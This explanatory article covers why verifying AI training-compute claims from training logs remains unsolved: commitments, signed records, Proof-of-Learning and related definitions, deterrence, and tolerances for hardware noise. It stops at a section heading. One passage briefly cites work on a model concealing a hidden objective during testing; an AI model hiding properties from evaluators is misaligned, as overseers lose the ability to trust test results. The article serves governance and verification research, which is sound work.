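# Verifying claims about AI training from training logs: why it remains an open problem

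## What a training log contains and what it is meant to prove

A training log is a developer's record of the data and settings used to train an AI model, along with copies of the model saved during training. Training-log verification is the attempt to draw trustworthy claims from this record, especially about how much computation the training used, even when the developer had a motive to falsify it. This matters to regulators because several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. It matters to states because a treaty limiting AI development would need a way to detect violations. No working system exists. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that regulators have no technical tool for checking developers' claims about training runs, though they think a proof of concept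 could be ready in about three years.

The Prover is the party that trained the model and makes claims about it, and the Verifier is the regulator, auditor, other state or other party that checks those claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses these terms in a proposal for monitoring large training runs, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that paper. Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.

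### How training works and what developers record

A neural network is a very large formula, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. The developer first fills the weights with random values. A program then takes a batch, meaning a small portion of the training data, runs it through the network and measures how far the network's predictions fall from the right answers. This error is the loss. Calculus gives the gradient, which shows for every weight how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it. One such update is a gradient step. In its simplest form it is

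Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ, Dₜ)

where Wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Dₜ for the next batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a setting that fixes the size of the step. Large runs repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The Llama run occupied 16,384 chips and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

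Given the same weights, batch and settings, the formula yields the same next weights. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and order the data, but a computer's generator repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. In theory, anyone who has the code, the settings, the seed and the data in their original order can therefore repeat the run and get the same model. In practice, chips round sums slightly differently from one run to the next, so a repeated run may not produce exactly the same model.

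Developers keep much of this information for their own reasons. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment in training, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work and they can return to an earlier point if a run goes wrong. Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, and Shavit points out that a checkpoint must include these for training to resume from it. Developers save checkpoints only at intervals because the files are so large. One copy of the Llama weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of a million steps would take 810 petabytes.

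Shavit calls the full record the training transcript and writes it as T = {M, D, W}. M contains the settings, the seed and the definition of the loss; D is the ordered sequence of batches; W is the series of checkpoints. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. A developer with good engineering habits already has most of a transcript, but may not have kept all of it, in order, for a later inspection.

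### Hashes and commitments

A developer can easily edit files on its own disks. The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. Publishing a log's hash, called a commitment, therefore fixes the log's contents without revealing them. The developer can hand over the log a year later and show that it hasn't changed since the hash was published.

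A Merkle root is a single hash that lets a developer prove an item belongs to a dataset without producing all the others. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset would require every item for the same check. To compute a Merkle root, the developer hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. To show later that a particular item was in a dataset of a billion, the developer reveals the item and about thirty hashes along the path to the root. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer publish one combined hash before training starts, covering the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.

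A commitment proves that a log existed by a certain time, but a Prover can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that if every commitment comes from the trainer, the commitments could be consistent with one another and still describe computations that never happened. They also want an independent record, in their case from a device that captures the traffic between the machines.

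### Who wants to check what

Shavit considers two cases: a government overseeing companies on its territory, and states overseeing each other. In both, he assumes the Prover would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on states and ask how the United States and China might each verify that the other is keeping an agreement. One method they describe is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator lists what its chips did. The Verifier checks the list, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to carry out a forbidden training run.

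Domestic rules already exist. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the provision's text as of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold without a new act of parliament. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

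American states then adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Both are aimed mainly at developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also enacted a law, which requires outside evaluators, while California and New York make them optional, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These state laws may be short-lived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override them. For now, the Llama run would be above the European threshold and below the American ones.

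Enforcement of these thresholds starts with what the developer reports. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that demonstrates it. A provider that believes it is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission under this article. The Commission may itself designate an unreported model with systemic risk if it becomes aware of one, but the article does not specify how it would find out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers make a false report riskier to file, but they do not give officials a way to tell a false compute figure from a true one. Erben, Negele and colleagues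 (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examined this gap for the Commission and treated undeclared runs as a separate problem from false figures for declared runs. Their candidate remedies include comparing two independent estimates of compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

Access to the finished model gives limited help in checking how much compute its training used. Tests measure what the model can do now, while a compute threshold concerns how it was trained, and models trained with very different amounts of compute can get the same score. A developer with cleaner data or a more efficient method may match a competitor that used several times as much compute. The weights contain no record of how many operations went into them. In the other direction, Shavit noted in 2023 that the known relationships between compute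 and performance did not reliably predict what a model would be able to do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a similar point about hidden objectives. A model that conceals a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. The paper concerns what is inside a model, not how it was trained, so this is only an analogy, but in both cases two different explanations fit the same test results, and more results of the same kind would not show which is correct.

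### Shavit's three parts

Shavit's proposal therefore starts with the chips that do the training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory (a weight snapshot), and stores a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because a Prover that knew it in advance could choose what the chip would record.

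An inspector can learn almost nothing from a hash of one fragment of a model. For every snapshot, the Prover must therefore produce a training transcript containing data and settings that would produce weights with exactly that fragment. The Verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine and, if it is, uses it to establish the facts that the rule concerns.

The remaining part is a register of who owns each chip, kept up to date from the factory onward. It lets the Verifier pick chips at random for inspection, and it is meant to rule out a secret stockpile. Shavit thought this feasible because so few factories could make such chips at the required precision. In 2023 he counted fewer than two dozen worldwide. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks nuclear material so that a state can run reactors without its neighbours having to trust that it isn't building bombs.

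From an authentic transcript Shavit hopes to establish four kinds of fact:

- the total training compute;
- properties of the data, such as whether a text collection includes code for breaking into computers;
- the settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward);
- the finished model's performance on agreed benchmarks.

A rule could combine them, for example by saying that a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, using more than a certain number of FLOP, must not score above a certain level on a certain test. For the test score, the transcript is meant to show that the tested model is the one the chips actually produced, since the test itself reveals little about training.

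### From log to claim in five premises

Shavit gives four reasons why rerunning the entire training is not a workable way to check a transcript. The Prover will not hand over its data and weights. The rerun would take as much compute as the original. Small differences between chips make even two honest runs diverge. The Prover might also be able to construct a spoofed transcript, one that differs substantially from what it really ran but ends in the same weights. Any check that uses less compute has to overcome these problems and also connect the files to events in a real data centre. The full argument from a log to a trustworthy claim needs five premises.

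1. The logged steps reproduce. Training from one logged checkpoint, on the logged data and with the logged settings, leads to the next logged checkpoint. The two may differ by no more than the tolerance, the largest gap that the Verifier accepts as hardware noise. This property is faithfulness.
2. Checking a few segments speaks for all of them.
3. No other history fits the weights. More exactly, nobody can feasibly find a different transcript that leads to the same place. This is uniqueness.
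4. The log matches what real chips did.
5. The claimed figure follows from the log, and the log omits no relevant training, data or chips. The second half of this is completeness.

Suppose a developer declares that a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and hands over a transcript that adds up to that figure. The Verifier re-runs one segment and gets a result close to the logged checkpoint. This shows that the segment is consistent with the log, but it doesn't check the segments the Verifier skipped. If the sample is good enough to support conclusions about the rest, the Verifier has a coherent history that ends in the right weights.

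The recorded history could still be false. If a false history is easier to produce and passes the same checks, re-running segments cannot distinguish it from the real one. Shavit is optimistic because there are so many possible outcomes. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a fragment of a model can take far more than 2 to the power of a million different values, so a false account is very unlikely to match the recorded weights by chance. But a determined Prover would not rely on chance. Shavit says only that finding a second valid transcript is plausibly very hard, and he leaves the proof to others.

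The files described so far could all be in order without showing when the training took place or on which machines. The weight snapshots are meant to supply that link. Even then, the log does not establish the developer's claim of "less than 10²⁵" FLOP. An authentic log of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP shows that the model stayed under that limit only if no other training took place before, during or after the logged run. A Verifier enforcing a ceiling therefore needs evidence that the log is complete. A Verifier confirming a large run does not, because an authentic log of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to show that the model went over the limit.

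For all five premises, the checking must add little overhead and keep trade secrets safe. Shavit remarks that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent far more readily than one of 20 percent, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set their own limit at a single-digit percentage. Protecting trade secrets is difficult because a transcript consists of what a developer guards most closely. Shavit proposes that the Prover hand over only hashes at first, and later open the files inside a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states, and they judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. They also think that inspectors inside the data centres can often make up for technology that does not exist yet, provided that governments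 agree to admit them.

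## Three definitions of a proof about training

Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can check it. The signature shows who signed a statement and whether the statement has changed since. Like a commitment, it does not show that the statement was true when it was signed. Two 2026 designs for signed training records deal with this problem very differently.

### Signed records

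*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a list of claims about each model: the data and code, the software versions, hashes of the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and when the run started and ended. The signature also covers the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach the claims to a different file. When an organisation wants to use the model, a program checks the signature, scans the files for malicious code, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

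This helps a company that downloads models from a public site and worries that someone tampered with one on the way. But no step repeats any of the training, so if a developer trained for six weeks and signs a statement that it trained for two, the signature is still valid. Tan and colleagues don't claim that their checks would stop an adversary who adapts to them, and their four-page position paper has no experimental results yet.

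*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) ties the proof more closely to the training by having a neutral platform carry it out. The user sends a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting record, called an AI bill of materials. In the paper's tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

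Here a valid signature does show that the stated training took place, if the Verifier trusts the platform and nobody has stolen its key or broken into its machines. But developers lose control of their own training. The prototype runs only a few approved workflows, because a user who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record. A frontier developer would have to hand its data and methods to a platform with more than ten thousand chips, and a rival state would have to trust whoever ran it. Users can also upload an already trained model as the starting point, in which case the record identifies the file but doesn't show how the model was trained.

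### Three claims

A Verifier with no trusted witness has to find the evidence in the log itself. Three papers define what that evidence would have to establish. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) defined the concept of the same name. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined Proof-of-Training-Data. Shavit defined Proof-of-Training-Transcript in the proposal for monitoring chips.

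| | Proof-of-Learning | Proof-of-Training-Data | Proof-of-Training-Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Prover did the work of training this model | This dataset produced these weights | This data and these settings produced these weights |
| Likely cheater | Someone who got hold of the finished model | The party that trained it | The party that trained it |
| What the cheater knows | Weights, data and settings, but not the trainer's random choices | The complete true record | The complete true record |
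| What the cheater may spend | Less than the original training cost | Anything feasible | Anything below a limit F, which should be as high as possible |

Titles don't reliably indicate what a method proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "Proof of Training" in its full title, but its method proves only that a fixed set of weights reaches a stated loss on texts the auditor chose.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues had two disputes in mind. In one, somebody steals a model and claims to have trained it. In the other, a company pays outside workers to do part of its training and wants to know whether they did it. The real trainer has the model's intermediate states, which a thief lacks. A proof therefore consists of the checkpoints, a list of the data points used at each step, hashes of those data points, and other information such as the settings.

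The Verifier should accept an honest proof with high probability, and should detect a "dishonest spoof" with high probability. A spoof is dishonest if it passes verification and cost less to make than the training did. In terms of expected cost, the scheme should satisfy

C(verifying) ≤ C(training) ≤ C(cheating)

A thief who repeats the entire training has made what the paper calls an honest spoof. The scheme still works in this case, because having the stolen weights saved the thief no work. That standard is sensible for settling ownership, but it fails for a regulator, because a developer that has broken a compute limit has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay again for a false account of it.

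Proof-of-Learning assumes that the cheater does not know the order of the batches, the starting weights or the random seeds. This assumption fails too, because a developer lying about its own run knows all three, though not the rounding noise in its chips.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues therefore start from a Prover that trained the model and wants to hide how. The Prover trained on a dataset D* with settings M*, and obtained final weights W* and a "witness" J*, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The Verifier must accept this true account with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁. Now take any computationally feasible method that starts from the true account and produces a false one, (D, M, J), in which D differs from D*. The definition requires that

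Pr[the Verifier rejects (D, M, J) for W*] ≥ 1 − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are both much smaller than one half. "Computationally feasible" rules out such things as breaking a hash function. It doesn't rule out spending two or ten times the cost of the original run.

In this paper, Choi and colleagues introduce the first and third of the five premises, the reported faithfulness and uniqueness of a log, as the two conditions a protocol must meet in practice to deliver the guarantee. They say that their own methods are heuristics and do not provably deliver it.

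The definition requires the Verifier to reject a report only when the reported *data* is false, which leaves a gap for false claims about compute. Suppose a developer trained on its dataset ten times but reports a single pass. If the number of passes counts as a setting, then D equals D*, and the Verifier doesn't have to reject the report, even though it understates the compute by a factor of ten. A good protocol would probably catch this anyway, for instance by re-running part of the log.

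### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit's definition covers the settings as well. It describes a pair of procedures (R, V), where R tells the Prover how to train and what to report, and V tells the Verifier how to check. A spoofed transcript T′ is one that differs substantially from the true transcript T, in at least one of two ways:

- the data differs by at least δ₃, measured by how many data points one would have to insert or delete to get from one dataset to the other;
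- the settings differ by at least δ₄ on some suitable measure.

The pair is "J-efficient" if checking takes at most J time. It is "F-hard" if there is no algorithm A that runs in less than F time and turns the true transcript into a spoof for which

Pr[V accepts A(T)] > 1 − δ₂

Shavit calls this problem strictly harder than Proof-of-Learning because the Prover holds the true transcript, so it can alter a real history instead of inventing one from the finished weights. The Prover may also spend more than the original run cost. Shavit's example is a developer willing to pay double to carry out a forbidden run undetected. A Verifier can at most make a convincing spoof so expensive that cheating becomes impractical.

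Both reasons apply equally to Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof-of-Training-Transcript is the hardest of the three because the settings have to be right too. Shavit's scheme adds another difficulty, because the chip records only a fragment of the model, so a false transcript needs to match the true weights only on that fragment. Shavit suspects that this doesn't make cheating much easier, since the invented remainder would need a plausible training history of its own, but doesn't prove it. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as proving that a transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the recorded fragments. This is stronger than Shavit's formula, which contains two thresholds and a probability.

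### How likely must detection be?

The probability matters because Shavit and Choi et al. both treat the Prover as a "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat only if it is likely to go unnoticed. The term comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* used it for participants who fall between two standard models. Semi-honest participants follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, while malicious ones do whatever they like. Companies and governments often fit neither model, because they would cheat if they could do so without the embarrassment of being caught.

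A protocol in this model has a deterrence factor ε, which is the minimum probability that someone who attempts to cheat will be caught. The guarantee holds for all adversaries, including reckless ones. Aumann and Lindell rejected a definition that covered only adversaries whose behaviour is practically indistinguishable from honest behaviour. That definition would exclude anyone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, so there would be no guarantee against them.

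Shavit's hardness condition has a similar weakness if we read it literally and assume δ₂ is small, as is usual for such symbols. If δ₂ is 0.05, the condition rules out only algorithms whose spoofs the Verifier accepts more than 95 percent of the time. A protocol could still count as "F-hard" if a spoofing method succeeded 90 percent of the time, and many developers would be willing to try a method with that success rate.

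Shavit's definition can be repaired by taking δ₂ to be large. Shavit says that δ₁ is small but never says so of δ₂. If no spoof is accepted with a probability above 1 − δ₂, the Verifier rejects every spoof with a probability of at least δ₂, so δ₂ is the deterrence factor. At δ₂ = 0.9, every spoof made in less than F time has at least a 90 percent chance of rejection. This fits Shavit's informal summary, in which the Verifier accepts only original transcripts. In Choi and colleagues' formula, δ₂ has the opposite role and must be small.

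The required deterrence factor depends on the stakes. As a rough model, suppose a developer gains G from an undetected violation but, if caught, gains nothing and loses L. Cheating has a positive expected value when the probability of detection is below G/(G + L). A 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is nine times the gain, but a 50 percent chance is needed if the two are equal. Between states, the gain could be a military advantage and there may be no court to impose a penalty, so a check that would deter a company might do little to deter a government.

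The detection rate also has to apply to each false log rather than to each developer. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a participant who behaves honestly 99 percent of the time. Even a perfect protocol can catch this participant cheating in at most 1 percent of all interactions, so the sensible measure is the share of cheating that is detected. For training logs, a developer's long record of honest transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a given transcript is honest.

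Shavit hopes secrecy will provide some deterrence. The Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will apply, and the Verifier can keep a private collection of tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear activity. This could deter a cautious Prover, but outsiders can't examine a secret test, so its deterrent effect is hard to estimate credibly.

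### How large must the lie be?

Choi and colleagues' definition is strict about size as well as probability, since the Verifier must reject any dataset that differs from the true one, even by a single data point. Later in the same section of their paper, they concede that a check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. They therefore concentrate on spoofs that change a substantial fraction of the data. No efficient protocol of the kind they propose can meet their definition as written.

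Shavit's threshold δ₃ avoids this problem by not counting small differences as spoofs. The most useful definition would combine that threshold with Choi and colleagues' requirement to reject spoofs with high probability. The right threshold depends on the claim. If the claim is about total compute, a few missing data points in a dataset of billions don't matter to a regulator. If the claim is that the data contained no instructions for building a weapon, or nothing that would plant a hidden backdoor in the model, a few data points may be enough to make it false. Choi and colleagues accept that their methods cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations, because a few data points can be enough to cause them.

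*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) states its guarantee in a form that handles both problems. The system writes a signed record of every training step and replays a random sample of the steps as training proceeds. If at least k of the recorded steps are false, the probability that the Verifier accepts the record is at most ε₁(k, c), where c is the protocol's configuration. The guarantee can therefore be weak for one false step and strong for a thousand, and a regulator can see how much falsification it should expect to miss.

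They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Replaying 1 percent of the steps slowed training by up to 19 percent in their main tests, close to the 20 percent overhead that Shavit thought developers would resist.

Their practical version also relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and it assumes that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify that program. This assumption may be good enough for the system's main purpose, which is to make published research more trustworthy, but it is harder to justify when the trainer is a state with professional hackers.

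### Where does a run begin?

Two simple cases show how much depends on the rules that accompany a definition.

A log could declare the final weights to be the starting point. Such a log contains no training steps, so the Verifier can't find an error by re-running them, and its total compute is zero. All three definitions treat it as a spoof, Proof-of-Learning because it takes almost no compute to produce, and the other two because it leaves out all the data. But the Verifier still needs a rule for recognising it, and each paper supplies one by restricting how a run may start.

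Jia and colleagues require the starting weights either to come with their own proof or to pass a statistical test that compares them with the random distribution from which the Prover says it drew them. In experiments with two image classifiers, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other, when both were still barely better than guessing. Fully trained weights would therefore fail easily. Choi and colleagues object that the test is loose enough for a determined Prover to exploit, and instead require starting weights that the Verifier can recompute from a seed derived from the dataset. Shavit similarly requires every run to start from weights that a publicly known generator produces from a short seed.

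The harder case is one long run that the developer reports as several short ones. Suppose a developer reports three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and each run after the first starts from the weights where the previous one ended. Each run is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the final model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total. All the logged steps happened and every segment would reproduce, so the only false claim is that the three runs were separate.

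None of the three definitions determines whether this is a spoof. Under Proof-of-Learning's rule about computational work, it isn't dishonest, because the developer did all the work. Under the other two, the answer depends on what counts as the true run. If a run may start from any weights, the third log accurately describes the third run.

The rules about starting weights have to close this gap too. Shavit's rule excludes the second and third runs because they don't start from freshly generated weights, and Choi and colleagues' seed has the same effect. But in an extension for data that arrives in stages, Choi and colleagues let the Prover make a new seed for each dataset and continue from the weights it already has. A Verifier that permits this has to treat all the stages as one transcript to keep the gap closed.

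Jia and colleagues take a more permissive approach, which they call a chain of trust. A run may start from trained weights if the Prover also supplies the proof for those weights, and so on back to a random start. The Verifier then has every log in the chain and can add up the compute. This suits the European rule, which counts cumulative compute, and developers, who often build on a model they already have. But errors accumulate along the chain. If the Verifier accepts each honest proof 95 percent of the time, it accepts an honest chain of three only about 86 percent of the time.

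Liu and Sharma's system leaves this question to the Verifier, who must already have the complete starting state. Their guarantee covers every update from that state onward, so if the starting state is itself a trained model, somebody still has to account for the compute used to train it.

Many developers start with a model that another company has published, often without the data or intermediate checkpoints. Under the rules in all three papers, even an honest developer in this position could not produce an acceptable log of its own model unless the original company had kept a transcript and would let the Verifier check it.

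## Re-running parts of the log and the problem of hardware noise

The most direct test of a log is to re-run part of the training it describes. The Verifier starts from one logged checkpoint and checks whether training reaches the next. Because of hardware noise, the result rarely matches exactly, even when the log is accurate. The Verifier can tolerate small differences, which makes it easier for a false log to pass, or it can require the Prover to train in a way that repeats exactly, which slows training.

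### The basic check

A Verifier with access to the Prover's files proceeds as follows.

1. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, along with any running averages that the training method keeps, and compares the file's hash with the Prover's commitment.
2. It fetches the batches that the log lists for the segment and checks their hashes too.
3. It sets up the same software with the logged settings and random seeds.
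4. It trains up to the step at which the Prover saved the next checkpoint.
5. It measures the distance between its own weights and the logged ones, and accepts the segment if the distance is below the tolerance.

The usual distance is the ordinary geometric one, extended to billions of dimensions: subtract the two sets of weights, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Let Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ be the logged checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ the weights that the Verifier computes. Jia and colleagues accept the segment if

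‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖ < τ

where τ is the tolerance. The Verifier sets it in advance so that

honest error < τ ≪ d_ref

Here d_ref is a reference distance, measured between the final weights of two complete training runs that make different random choices. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier repeatedly, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The final weights of two runs were 71.5 apart on average, while their distance from zero was about 55.5. Two arrows of that length at right angles would have tips about 78.5 apart, so the runs ended in almost unrelated places.

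A tolerance far below d_ref therefore rules out confusing one full run with another. But a single segment may move the weights only a tiny part of that distance, and a tolerance that looks strict for the run may be loose for the segment. Choi and colleagues use an error that takes the length of the segment into account:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The denominator is the average of the distance that the Verifier's training moved the weights and the distance recorded in the log. For example, if both movements have length 10 and end 0.1 apart, the normalised error is 1 percent. If both have length 0.2, the same gap gives an error of 50 percent. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for movements in exactly opposite directions. The inequality has to hold with high probability over the hardware noise.

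Choi and colleagues tried the check on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so re-running one segment took about an eighteenth of the computation of the full run. In some runs they added undeclared data to one segment, either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent computer code. They then compared the re-running error with the distances between several honest repetitions, and could detect even the smaller addition. This is good evidence that the check works for ordinary falsehoods when the noise is low, but the model was tiny by current standards and all the experiments used the same type of chip.

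### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸. In the common 32-bit format the answer is 0, because the sum of 10⁸ and 10⁻⁶ is rounded to 10⁸. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 10⁻⁶.

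Many small processors on a training chip work in parallel, each computing part of a gradient. In the fastest programs, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of these additions can change between two runs on the same chip because it depends on tiny delays, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one gradient calculation ten times with identical inputs, the largest deviation averaged between 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the type of calculation. The deviation was exactly zero when they fixed the order of the additions.

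Re-running training on a different type of chip introduces further differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that chips differ in the number of processors and the amount of fast memory, so programs split the same matrix multiplication into different pieces and add them up in a different order. Software libraries also often have several algorithms for the same operation and may use a different one on another machine. In the paper's experiments, three types of Nvidia chip produced different weights from the same software version and random seed, even with the library's settings for repeatable results switched on. Models trained on different types of chip can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree on many individual predictions.

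These deviations can grow beyond the size of a rounding error because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. The Verifier limits this growth to one segment by restarting from a logged checkpoint. Shorter segments accumulate less noise and so allow a stricter tolerance, but the Prover has to store more checkpoints. Fang and colleagues insist that the Verifier should choose the interval between checkpoints. They criticise earlier experiments that let the attacker choose it and allowed the recomputed model to differ from the logged one by 10 percent after 100 steps.

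### How large should the tolerance be?

Fang and colleagues treat choosing the tolerance as a problem of telling honest steps from false ones. When an honest step is repeated many times, the results scatter around their average. The Verifier accepts any result within the tolerance of that average. As the tolerance grows, the share of honest results accepted rises smoothly from none to all. So for any share the Verifier wants to accept, such as 99 percent, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it.

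The same reasoning works for false steps, given some assumption about what they look like. As the ball grows it takes in more of them, so there is a largest tolerance that still keeps the share of accepted false steps below a chosen limit. If the smallest tolerance for honest steps is lower than the largest for false ones, the Verifier can meet both aims, and should use the smaller value because extra room helps only a cheater. If the two cross, no tolerance will do. The numbers in this table are invented:

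| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tolerance that accepts 99% of honest segments | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Largest tolerance that accepts at most 1% of false segments | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Tolerances that meet both aims | 0.004 to 0.010 | None |

In the high-noise case, a Verifier that sets the distance threshold at 0.010 will reject too many honest segments, and one that sets it at 0.015 will accept too many false ones. Measuring the same distance more carefully won't help, so the Verifier needs less noise, shorter segments or a different test.

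Even if the Verifier accepts honest segments 99 percent of the time, an honest log passes all of 100 segment checks only about 37 percent of the time, assuming the segments' errors are independent. Raising that to 95 percent requires an acceptance rate of about 99.95 percent per segment, and therefore a larger tolerance. The Verifier could instead allow a few failures, but that would also make it easier for a false log to pass.

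The upper limit is the weaker part of the analysis. Hardware noise doesn't respond to the Verifier's choices, so one could at least measure its distribution. Someone producing false steps, however, may know the tolerance and choose steps that fit inside it. A limit calculated from one collection of false steps is therefore weak evidence of what a different method would produce.

### Why nobody can build the best tolerance

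The analysis shows that each step has a best tolerance but doesn't give its value. Finding it requires the distribution of honest results at that step, and Fang and colleagues point out that this distribution depends on the Prover's hardware and software. It can also depend on the current weights and settings. Without a model that predicts the noise from these factors, the Verifier would have to repeat each step many times to measure how much the results vary, and checking would take more compute than training.

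Jia and colleagues avoided this by using the same tolerance throughout, which assumes that honest errors follow the same distribution at every step. But steps vary in size, partly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. A tolerance loose enough for the noisiest part of a run may be larger than an entire step in another part, where the check then can't distinguish correct training from incorrect training. Fang and colleagues showed that spoofs requiring far less computation than training can pass the original check, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version that withstands such attacks as an unsolved problem.

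An obvious improvement is to scale the tolerance to the size of the step. If g is the movement in the log and ĝ the movement that the Verifier gets, Fang and colleagues suggest accepting only if

‖g − ĝ‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖ĝ‖)

where α is a constant. This limits the angle between the two movements as well as the distance, because a gap that is small compared with both of them can't turn one far away from the other. Direction matters because training succeeds in spite of the noise, so the noise can't often be sending the weights the wrong way. With α = 1, the angle must be below 60 degrees. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so this excludes a great deal. In their experiments the rule with α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time.

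They don't claim to have proved it secure. The right limit on the angle, like the right distance, depends on the chip and the libraries, and there is still no model of the noise to set it with. They also leave open whether an adversary could get past even the best possible rule. Scaling may also create a problem for honest developers, because rounding errors need not shrink in proportion to the steps. When the steps become very small, noise could make up a larger part of each one and push honest segments over the limit.

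Two systems from 2026 try to measure the noise instead of modelling it. *SciCheck* (2026) carries out a complete reference run and uses it to set the tolerance. For networks with 300,000 weights, the whole verification took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network. Nearly all of this time went into learning what honest training looks like. For one type of network, retraining took 24.8 seconds, while re-running ten sampled segments took 0.38 seconds. A regulator could hardly repeat a run the size of Llama's to calibrate a single inspection, so it would need a reference that remains valid for many segments or many runs.

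*OVIG* (2026) also calibrates its limit by experiment, before the Prover starts training. A committee then accepts the result by default and re-runs randomly chosen parts. The paper reports 4.75 times less added computation than a system based on exact repetition and about 1,149 times less storage and transmission, and OVIG detected all the attacks in the tests. But the computation figure leaves out the calibration, which the paper treats as a one-time step. That is reasonable for a company that trains many similar models on the same machines, but less so for a frontier developer whose next run uses new chips, a new model and new software. The scheme also needs a majority of the committee to be honest, and two rival states may not be able to agree on such a committee.

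### Removing the noise

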